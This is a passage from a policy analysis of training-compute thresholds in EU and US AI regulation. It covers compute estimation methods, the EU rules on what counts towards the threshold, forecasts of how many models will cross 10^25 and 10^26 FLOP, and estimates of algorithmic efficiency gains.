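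Final training runs may use only a small part of a company's computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or inference (running finished models for users).

The newest chips also suit inference better than their rated speeds suggest. An autumn 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Serving users depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its speed, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* also notes. A growing part of what the money buys therefore doesn't show up in FLOP, although these figures measure what the chips can do, not how developers divide them between users and training.

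### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. These spending figures are rough because they rest on press reports of the company's projections. A fall in s × r (the share of the chips that goes to the largest run) would explain how training compute could fall while spending rose.

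The run was smaller because the training method changed. Developers first pre-train a model on a very large collection of text, then post-train it on examples and graded tasks. Until recently, pre-training took about a hundred times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With these methods, a developer could get the same performance from about a tenth of the pre-training. In a round-number example from Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training before the change, and $20 million and $2 million after it.

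OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, it lacked the time. Post-training at that scale requires a lot of good data and many experiments, which take longer on a bigger model, and competitors were already ahead of OpenAI at coding.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right and GPT-5 used less, OpenAI's best model of August 2025 was below the American threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, which would have put it far above the threshold.

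GPT-5 was not a complete exception. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest runs weren't producing the best models, so a threshold that stays a constant distance from the largest run can rise above the compute used to train the most capable models, even when the formula works as intended.

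Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up a large part of total training compute and push the total up. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since introduced GPT-6 Astra, but there may be no public figure for its training compute to check this prediction.

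OpenAI had enough chips for a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At half their rated speed for 100 days, these would perform about 7 × 10^27 operations, over a hundred times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5. No company would use all its chips for one run for that long, but a tenth of them could perform 7 × 10^26 operations in the same time. When training runs stay the same size while companies are rapidly adding computing capacity, a regulator shouldn't assume that the next run will be a similar size.

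### What happens if companies build too much

A building boom can end with more data centres than customers want to rent at current prices. The owners have already paid for the chips, so they lose less by renting them out at any price above their running cost than by switching them off.

That running cost is low. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents is about 1.1 kilowatts each, which costs about 11 cents an hour if electricity is 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Staff and repairs add to this, but in a bad market rents could still fall far below the $1.80 an hour in Heim and Koessler's cost estimate.

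At $1.80 an hour, a company with $20 million to spend on computing can train a model with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the rent falls to 50 cents, the same $20 million buys 10^26 FLOP, and the company crosses the American threshold without raising its budget. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would then cost about $2 million, which many start-ups and some university groups could afford.

The spare capacity wouldn't have to be large by the industry's standards. One percent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, used at half speed for 100 days, could complete nearly seven training runs of 10^26 FLOP or nearly seventy of 10^25.

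An overshoot followed by a slump would therefore affect a fixed threshold in two stages. During the boom, the biggest companies bid up the price of computing, which makes it harder for smaller developers to reach the threshold. After the boom, the largest runs stop growing, but smaller developers start to cross the threshold. It may then cover more models when a regulator looking at the spending figures expects fewer. Many of these models could be cases of over-capture, since a company with weaker methods gets a weaker model from the same compute.

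Besides cheap chips, such a company needs data, staff and a group of chips connected well enough to train one model. Owners of spare chips might also prefer to use them to serve users. 2026 looks like the first stage, because Epoch AI reports that supply is tight and that the hourly price of AI chips has risen about 30 percent.

### Estimating a model's compute

A developer can add up its own training compute from its records. Outsiders have to estimate it from what the developer has disclosed, and their estimates are more accurate when it has disclosed more.

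With details of the hardware, the estimate follows the last links of the spending chain:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, H is the rated speed of one chip, and L and U mean the same as before. In one of the European Commission's examples, the developer of a language model reported using 370,000 H100-hours. At 50 percent utilisation, this gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. They may also have to guess the number format, which matters because an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Under the Commission's guidelines, an operation counts the same whatever its precision, so a wrong guess can double or halve the estimate. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets more counted operations for its money.

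The second method needs no hardware details:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is now the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed in training. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter per token. If a developer trains on the same text several times, D includes the tokens from every pass.

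Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. If a model has 500 billion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the full number would overstate the compute tenfold.

Training a model with 49 billion active parameters, the number in Mistral Large 4 from the French company Mistral, takes 6 × 49 billion, or about 2.9 × 10^11, operations per token. Training therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 340 trillion. The Commission's examples include two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so 34 trillion is within known practice. Reaching 10^26, the American threshold, would take over nine times the text used to train those two models, or a great deal of additional reinforcement learning. A developer that keeps its models at this size could stay below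 that threshold for years without trying to.

The formula underestimates the total if it includes only pre-training text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task before the developer uses any of them to adjust the parameters. Generating these attempts takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Developers rarely say how many attempts were generated.

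When a developer discloses neither the hardware nor the data, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score, and takes the median of these estimates.

To check the method, Epoch AI left out each model of known compute in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

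An error of that size can easily put an estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. If an estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 is wrong by a factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26.

Benchmark estimates also overstate compute as algorithms improve, because a newer model can get the same score with less compute than the older models on the curve. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason, and doesn't use it for reasoning models at all. The method can't be used to identify a very capable model built with little compute, because it assumes the usual relation between capability and compute.

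Sometimes the only public evidence of a model's training compute is a statement about its cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That range runs almost exactly from the European threshold of 10^25 to the American threshold of 10^26.

Estimates of the same model's compute can differ by even more. A comment on the LessWrong forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much compute as either of two models trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. That is 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, five to nine times Epoch AI's figure. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 was well over the American threshold, and GPT-5 could have been too.

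Public information has become scarcer since then. Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed to be above 10^25 by mid-2025, but gave no figure for eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In May 2026 it noted that it had only limited data on closed models (those whose parameters the developer keeps private) after early 2025. There may be no public estimate for a closed model released in 2026, and any trend in the largest training runs that extends into 2026 is partly a guess.

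Regulators can ask the developer how much compute it used. A provider reporting to the European Commission may use any method, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, discuss checking a declared figure by comparing the hardware method with the parameter method. For example, if the parameters and pre-training data imply 10^25 operations but the chip records imply 3 × 10^25, the regulator can ask what the other two thirds were used for. They also consider protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which could reveal undeclared runs. They note that complex model designs are hard to measure and that standard methods are still needed.

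### What counts towards the total

Even a developer with perfect records needs to know which operations count under the law. The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed on this. For the 10^25 presumption, a provider should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. The following project is invented, but the last column follows the guidelines.

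| Computation | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including what the developer discards | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a separate reward model to mark the answers | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Experiments that failed | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
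| Training a larger model from which this one learned | 4.0 × 10^25 | No |

The company performed about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, but its countable total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The total exceeds the threshold because of synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote for training. A developer that generates a hundred samples and keeps ten has to count the operations used to generate all hundred. It need not count them if the data are publicly accessible, because the data may be indistinguishable from other public text. In that case, the total for the same model would be 8.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

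The exception for larger models could matter more. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. The operations the large model uses to write private training data count towards the small model's total, but the operations used to train the large model do not. This exception is sensible because one large model can teach dozens of small ones, and counting its training each time would put all of them over the threshold. But it also means a small model can inherit abilities that took far more compute to create than its own total shows.

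The American rules give less guidance on how to count compute. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but gives no detailed rules for synthetic data or distillation. The 2023 executive order set its threshold without explaining how to count compute toward it. Two careful developers could therefore report different totals for the same work, especially if they generate large amounts of training data.

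Under European law, a company that modifies someone else's model also normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original carries systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to carry it too, and the company has to notify the Commission. When the original developer trains the model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total.

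Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes a provider if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP. If the company neither knows nor can estimate the original's compute, its limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. The two limits can differ widely for the same original. If a model with systemic risk took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^26 before it becomes a provider, while one that can't estimate it can use only about a fiftieth as much. SB 1047 would have set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 however much compute the original took.

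The guidelines appear not to have changed since the European Commission issued them. The document and the Commission's download page are both dated 18 July 2025, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained the one-third rule that August. A law-firm update on Mondaq, a site that republishes such notes, dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, but it describes no new content, so the year is most likely an error.

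The Commission can revise the guidelines whenever experience or technology makes it necessary, and the list of what providers may leave out of the compute count is expressly open to change. The guidelines don't bind providers or the Court of Justice, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. If the Commission decided that providers had to count part of the larger model's training compute towards a distilled model's total, many more models would exceed 10^25 without any change to the Act's threshold.

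## Forecasting how many models a fixed threshold will cover

A legislator who wants to know whether a 10^26 threshold will still be workable in 2030 needs to know how many models will exceed it, as well as how large the largest will be. Researchers published two forecasts of the number of models in spring 2025. Both used Epoch AI's database of "notable" models. A model counts as notable if it set a record on a recognised test, gathered over 1,000 citations, reached a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to train or has clear historical importance. The forecasts share any gaps in that database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate data.

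### From the largest cluster to a count of models

Epoch AI calculates the compute of each year's largest training run from three of its six inputs: the cost of the hardware in the cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of the run. The forecast starts with a cluster worth about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025 and a run of 100 days. If each H100 costs $36,000, the middle of the researchers' price range, and runs at half its rated speed, the cluster would perform about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. The researchers estimate that Grok-3, the largest model at the time, was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

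The other three inputs describe the rest of the field: the number of notable models developers release each year, the number of those that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the distribution of model sizes since 2010. For each future year, the researchers express that distribution as fractions of the largest run and adjust its top end to match the chosen number of models above a tenth. They then draw as many models from it as they expect that year and count how many exceed the threshold.

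They do this for three scenarios, which differ in the cost of the largest cluster and in the two numbers of models.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
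| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade, and many developers share the investment.

The aggressive count is probably close to the upper limit. Training all the models in that scenario would take about 700 gigawatts in 2030, while central projections for all the world's AI data centres are about 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI had already halved the cost of the largest cluster from $2 trillion to $1 trillion because of this power constraint, and still calls the result plausible but unlikely.

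The same check led the researchers to cut the cost of the median scenario's cluster from roughly $300 billion to $200 billion. This scenario seems to include some slowing already, although they describe it as a continuation of the trend, with spending growing about threefold a year. A $3 billion cluster that tripled in cost every year from the start of 2025 would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028. It is therefore safer to tie the counts to the dollar figures than to a growth rate.

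### Starting from the world's total computing

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start by projecting the total compute used for AI worldwide. They then set aside a share for training released models and divide that share among models of different sizes.

To project the total, they combine two growth rates. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while the researcher Romeo Dean forecasts that all AI computing will grow 3.4-fold a year. They give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they admit is subjective, and get about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that released models will take 40 percent of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

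In the data, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 90 percent of each year's training compute. Those in the next factor of ten down use about 9 percent, those in the one below that about 0.9 percent, and so on. The largest run's own share was mostly between 10 and 50 percent in past years, and the forecasters allow anything from 5 to 50 percent. They then fill each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute runs out, and repeat this 1,000 times.

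The table gives their median totals, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

For the 10^26 threshold, Kumar and Manning's forecast is close to Epoch's median at first. They forecast 7 models at the end of 2025 and 24 a year later, while Epoch's medians are 10 and 30. By the end of 2027, Epoch's median is 80, almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Kumar and Manning assume slower growth and a falling share for training, which probably explains part of the gap.

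The growth rate stays between about 3.3 and 4.9 in 90% of their simulations, so even the low end of their intervals reflects rapid growth and does not show what would happen in a slump. Epoch's conservative scenario comes closer, but in it investment levels off and never falls.

### Why the count keeps rising in a slump

The pattern of sizes makes it possible to work out roughly what a slump would do. Each band below the top one gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size. Every band therefore contains about the same number of models. Call that number b, and let M be the largest run of the year and T the threshold. As long as M is larger than T, the number of new models above the threshold that year is roughly

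n = b × log10(M / T)

The logarithm is the number of factors of ten between the threshold and the largest run. This simplifies Kumar and Manning's method but reproduces the pattern of their results. At 4.1-fold growth, the logarithm rises by about 0.6 a year. If b is 15, in line with their median of 14 to 16 new models a year in the top band, each year should add about 9 more models than the year before. Their medians for 10^25 rise by 22, 32, 40 and 48 models in successive years.

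The table uses a threshold of 10^26, a largest run of 5 × 10^26, and the growth rates g used earlier for the three spending scenarios. The fourth row assumes the largest run never grows again.

| Growth of the largest run | New models above 10^26 after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1) | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Slowdown (g = 1.3) | 12 | 26 | 42 |
| Trend (g = 4.6) | 20 | 51 | 91 |
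| Overshoot (g = 6) | 22 | 56 | 101 |

Even with no growth, developers add about 10 models a year, because they keep training new ones of the size they can already afford. Slow spending therefore delays over-capture but does not prevent it. A legislator who wants a short list would count most of the added models as over-capture, while one who wants to hold ability constant would count few, if models of that size are still dangerous.

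Epoch's scenarios suggest that a plateau in investment and fewer developers would give the regulator a little over two extra years before the threshold covers 61 models. The conservative count reaches that number at the start of 2030, while the median count passes it in the second half of 2027. The aggressive scenario reaches 80 models at the start of 2027, one year before the median.

A threshold above the largest run covers no models until a run crosses it, and the date when that happens depends heavily on spending. From 5 × 10^26, the largest run would reach 10^28 in two years on trend but in more than eleven years at a g of 1.3. In Epoch AI's scenarios, which all have faster growth than that, the first model above 10^28 appears in 2027, 2028 or 2029. A legislator who raises a threshold above the largest run therefore makes its coverage more dependent on the spending forecast, at least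 for the first few years.

### What moves the forecasts most

The weakest assumption in the table above is that b stays at 15 in every row. If a slump drove out enough developers to cut b to 5 models per band, the slowdown would add 14 models in three years instead of 42. If a boom brought in enough developers to double b, the overshoot would add 203 instead of 101. Both changes are larger than the difference between the trend and overshoot rows.

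Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it varied one input at a time from its lowest value to its highest. In the first years, the number of models near the largest training run affects the count of models above 10^26 FLOP far more than investment does, but this input is relatively unimportant by 2030.

An invented example shows why. Suppose developers release 60 models in a year when the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Any model above 10^26 FLOP is within a factor of ten of the largest run, so if only 3 models are that close, at most 3 can exceed the threshold, and if 30 are that close, up to 30 can. Some years later, the largest run uses 10^29 FLOP, and 40 of the 60 models exceed 10^26. The forecasters keep the total at 60, so raising the number within a factor of ten of the largest from 3 to 30 means moving 27 smaller models into that range. About 18 of those were already above 10^26,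 so the count over the threshold rises from 40 to 49, whereas the same change could have raised it tenfold in the earlier year.

Investment has a weaker effect because it shifts every model by the same factor. If developers double their spending, each model in the forecast gets twice the compute, but only those that would have landed between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 newly cross 10^26. The investment scenarios also diverge slowly. All three start from the same $3 billion, and even in the conservative one, developers complete clusters costing roughly $10 billion before they stop.

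The total number of notable models and the spread of their sizes are the inputs that matter throughout. Replacing the spread seen in 2010 with the one seen in 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two. The total is one of the strongest influences on the 2030 count, but also one of the least certain. In Epoch AI's database, the yearly number of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021. The researchers attribute this mostly to delay, since a paper can take years to gather 1,000 citations, and a year-old copy of the database showed the decline beginning even earlier. They accept that part of the decline may be real, and a straight line fits the years from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than the exponential growth they use in the median scenario.

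Kumar and Manning's method fixes the year's total training compute and lets the number of models vary, so the share taken by the largest run affects the count at every size and in every year. There is room for about 5 models in each band if the largest run takes half of the year's compute, and about 56 if it takes a twentieth. Kumar and Manning give extra weight to small shares because they expect more developers to train at the largest scale. With even weights, their median forecast for the end of 2028 falls from 165 to 137 models above 10^25, and from 81 to 68 above 10^26.

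Growth has a similar effect over the tested range. At 3.7-fold growth a year, the median forecast for 2028 is 64 models above 10^26 FLOP, and at 4.9-fold it is 101. Anyone who expects an overshoot should therefore estimate how many companies will share in it before estimating how large the biggest cluster will be.

### Checking the forecasts against actual counts

Both groups tested their methods on past years. Epoch AI used data up to 2022 to forecast the number of new models in 2024 at four high thresholds, and was off by an average of 5 models. With data only up to 2019, before large language models such as GPT-3, it was off by 8.5. That error is respectable for a five-year forecast, but even an error of 5 is large at thresholds that only a few models cross in a year. Epoch AI also extended the past trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from investment, as its full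 method does, so the test is little evidence of how well the spending scenarios would perform.

Kumar and Manning checked their intervals against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside. In 2023, the database held 19 models above 10^24, while their method gave a median of 22 and a range of 13 to 44. They had used the same years to set up the method, so this is weaker evidence for their future intervals than they claim when they call it considerable. The end of 2024 is a fairer test. They expected 23 models above 10^25 and Epoch had found 24, although even here they had fixed the largest model at its known size.

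Public data covers only a short period after the forecasts. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 had 33 entries when updates stopped in mid-2025, plus 22 models that probably fell below the threshold but might not have. That was already above the low end of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had point estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI marked the Claude Opus 4 estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 as speculative, with a likely range that starts at 5 × 10^25.

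There seems to be no public count of models above either threshold for the end of 2025 or for 2026. Epoch AI's current database page explains how it selects and labels models but gives no total. The old list is missing important models. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models lists at least six released between November 2025 and June 2026, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5, but gives no compute figures for them. Nobody outside the companies can say whether 7, 10 or some other number of models had passed 10^26 by the end of 2025.

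The largest known training run gives a partial check. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok-3 came out in February 2025, it would by then have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either developers have trained much larger models without saying so, or the largest runs are now about a tenth of the size the trend predicts.

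Such a gap would be easier to explain by developers needing their chips for other things than by a lack of money. The Anthropic-Amazon site in Indiana has capital costs of about $35 billion, already more than the $30 billion at which the conservative scenario levels off in 2030, though the site's figure includes the building and power supply and the scenario's covers only hardware. Researcher Josh You, quoted in Transformer, estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have tied up about half of them for three months, which he says "would be pretty irresponsible" when the company also has users to serve and experiments to run.

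Both forecasts allow for a stall in the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning's range for the number of models above 10^27 at the end of 2026 includes zero. And if the largest runs have stalled at a few times 10^26, the count above 10^26 can still rise as other developers reach the same size. A stall would therefore cast more doubt on the forecasts for 10^27 and 10^28 than on those for the thresholds now in law.

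### From a database count to the models a law covers

Even an accurate forecast of Epoch's database would not tell the Commission or a state regulator how many cases to expect.

The largest difference is that the forecasts cover only notable models. When Epoch AI published its forecast, at least 324 models had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and the forecast extrapolates from the 84 of those that had a compute estimate. This hardly matters for models close to the largest training run, since nearly all of them are notable. But in the median scenario, 10^26 FLOP will be about as far below the largest run in 2030 as 10^23 was in 2025. If the forecast leaves out the same share of models then, the actual number above 10^26 FLOP would be about 900 rather than the forecast 235.

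Kumar and Manning tried to correct for the missing models by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute. Under their strongest correction, the median forecast for 2028 rises from 165 to 359 models above 10^25 FLOP, but only from 81 to 113 above 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is further below the largest training runs than the American threshold of 10^26, so the missing models affect the EU count more. The figures for a milder correction are identical in every cell to those for an unrelated test, so one of the two tables was probably copied by mistake.

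Variants are another source of error. Epoch's forecast counts a model and its later versions as one, but the list of 33 has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, even though both probably build on an earlier model. Neither forecast includes companies that become providers under EU law by modifying someone else's model.

Other differences make the legal count smaller. A developer has no duties under the AI Act for a model it offers only outside the EU. Four of the 33 models above 10^25 were Chinese and one was Saudi, and it is unclear how many of the five the developers meant to offer in Europe. The list also included Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta was still training. Kumar and Manning add that the rules may discourage companies from releasing the largest models in some markets, which would lower the count further.

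Three of the 33 were video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch listed no image generators, because models such as Recraft V3 ranked near the top of the leaderboards even though their developers were unlikely to have the resources for 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025 that the AI Act might not treat such models as general-purpose at all. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 made it more likely that they count as general-purpose, since the ability to generate images or video can now qualify a model. A provider could still argue that a video generator poses no systemic risk. Excluding video generators would reduce the count only slightly today, but the difference would grow if they became as expensive to train as language models.

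Both groups also report running totals, so a model that its developer withdrew in 2026 still counts in 2030. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the duty to notify can arise during training, so the Commission may learn of a model before it appears in any database.

The Commission's first enforcement steps show that the number of cases can differ greatly from the number of models above the 10^25 threshold. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. That duty also applies to general-purpose models below the threshold. The Commission sent separate requests about safety and security but did not name the recipients, so we can't use them to count the models in the systemic-risk class.

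For the American state laws, the number of companies matters more than the number of models, and neither group forecasts the number of companies. The 33 models above 10^25 came from a dozen developers, with OpenAI and Google accounting for 14 of the models. The two models with estimates above 10^26 came from xAI and Anthropic. If the same companies train most of the larger models, the number of models above 10^26 could rise tenfold while the number of developers that California, New York and Illinois have to supervise rises much less. The number of developers would rise faster if the next boom, or cheap chips after a bust, brought in companies that have never trained at this scale.

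## Allowing for efficiency: what can be built below the line

A model below a compute threshold can perform as well as one far above it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. In September, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It scored 65.9, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/130 of Grok 4's compute. This puts it below both the European and the American thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeds.

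The scores come from the data behind *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's relative efficiency, because the compute figures mostly leave out training after pre-training and because, according to one commenter, the Grok developer used large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods.

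Comparing models from one company avoids the second problem. Scher worked out that Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly a tenth of what Qwen2.5-72B had needed seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model did better on the tests. It uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its developer would have to train it on about 560 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times the 36 trillion used for the small models in the Commission's examples. So a model of this size will not cross either threshold through longer pre-training, however good it becomes.

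### How researchers measure efficiency

Suppose we plot ability against training compute for one training method. A better method reaches each level of ability with less compute, so its line lies further to the left, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by that gain. If methods have become four times as efficient since the base year, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, so it should match a 10^26 FLOP run using the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the idea this way but prefers the term "software progress", because much of the gain probably comes from better training data rather than better algorithms.

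The most cited estimate is that training efficiency improves about threefold a year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predict two standard collections of text. They fitted a statistical model relating performance to model size, data and date, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 14 months). The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. It also assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any one date. Epoch AI reports a criticism that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too fast, or too slow.

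A later estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's ability S depends on its training compute F as follows:

S = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the method. To find k, they looked at families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, where only the compute differs. They had enough data for three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly efficiency gain a is then:

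a = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends mostly on the twelve Llama models. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of about 4-fold a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20-fold. With statistical error included, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers also dropped models that they believed had learned from larger ones, because such a model's own training compute understates the total compute used to produce it.

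Scher kept those models in and used a simpler method. For each score on the Intelligence Index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The average is less trustworthy than the median because one score level has a slope of about 30,000-fold a year. Grok-3 reached that level first, in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it a week later with perhaps a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Grok-3 had used a lot of compute for what it could do, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week. Without Grok-3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another very large model, the weighted average falls to 44 while the median stays at 16. Scher's overall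 guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training together is 10-fold, with an interval from 2 to 50.

### Which estimate a legislator needs

These estimates answer different questions. In both papers, Ho and his colleagues mainly wanted to know how much improved methods contribute to progress among leading models. Scher asked how soon a developer can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. A legislator who wants to keep the threshold at the same level of ability needs the answer to Scher's question. That answer should include models that learned from larger ones, since a dangerous ability is no less dangerous when a developer obtains it that way.

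But his method is biased towards high rates. It picks the model with the lowest compute estimate at each score, so a mistakenly low estimate can set the trend. In early versions of his analysis, such errors in a couple of models produced rates such as 200-fold before he corrected them. Developers also train newer models with the current tests in mind, so older models look worse on those tests than they were.

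Other data suggest a figure between the extremes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fell 50-fold. That is about 6-fold a year if the fall took all the time from January 2023, when a model first passed this score, to March 2025. Progress shared by all developers was slower, at 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the study period, or about 3.5-fold a year. The rest came from methods particular to one company or one model. With small developers included, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold, so the result depends heavily on the single most efficient model in the data.

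The price of using AI also suggests slower general progress. Scher cites a finding that the price of a given level of test performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools four estimates, finds that the price-based rate is close to the pre-training rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic. A rate of 3- or 4-fold a year is therefore plausible for methods in general, and a higher rate is plausible for the best follower catching up with a known model.

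At a yearly gain of a, the compute for a given ability falls tenfold in 1 / log10(a) years.

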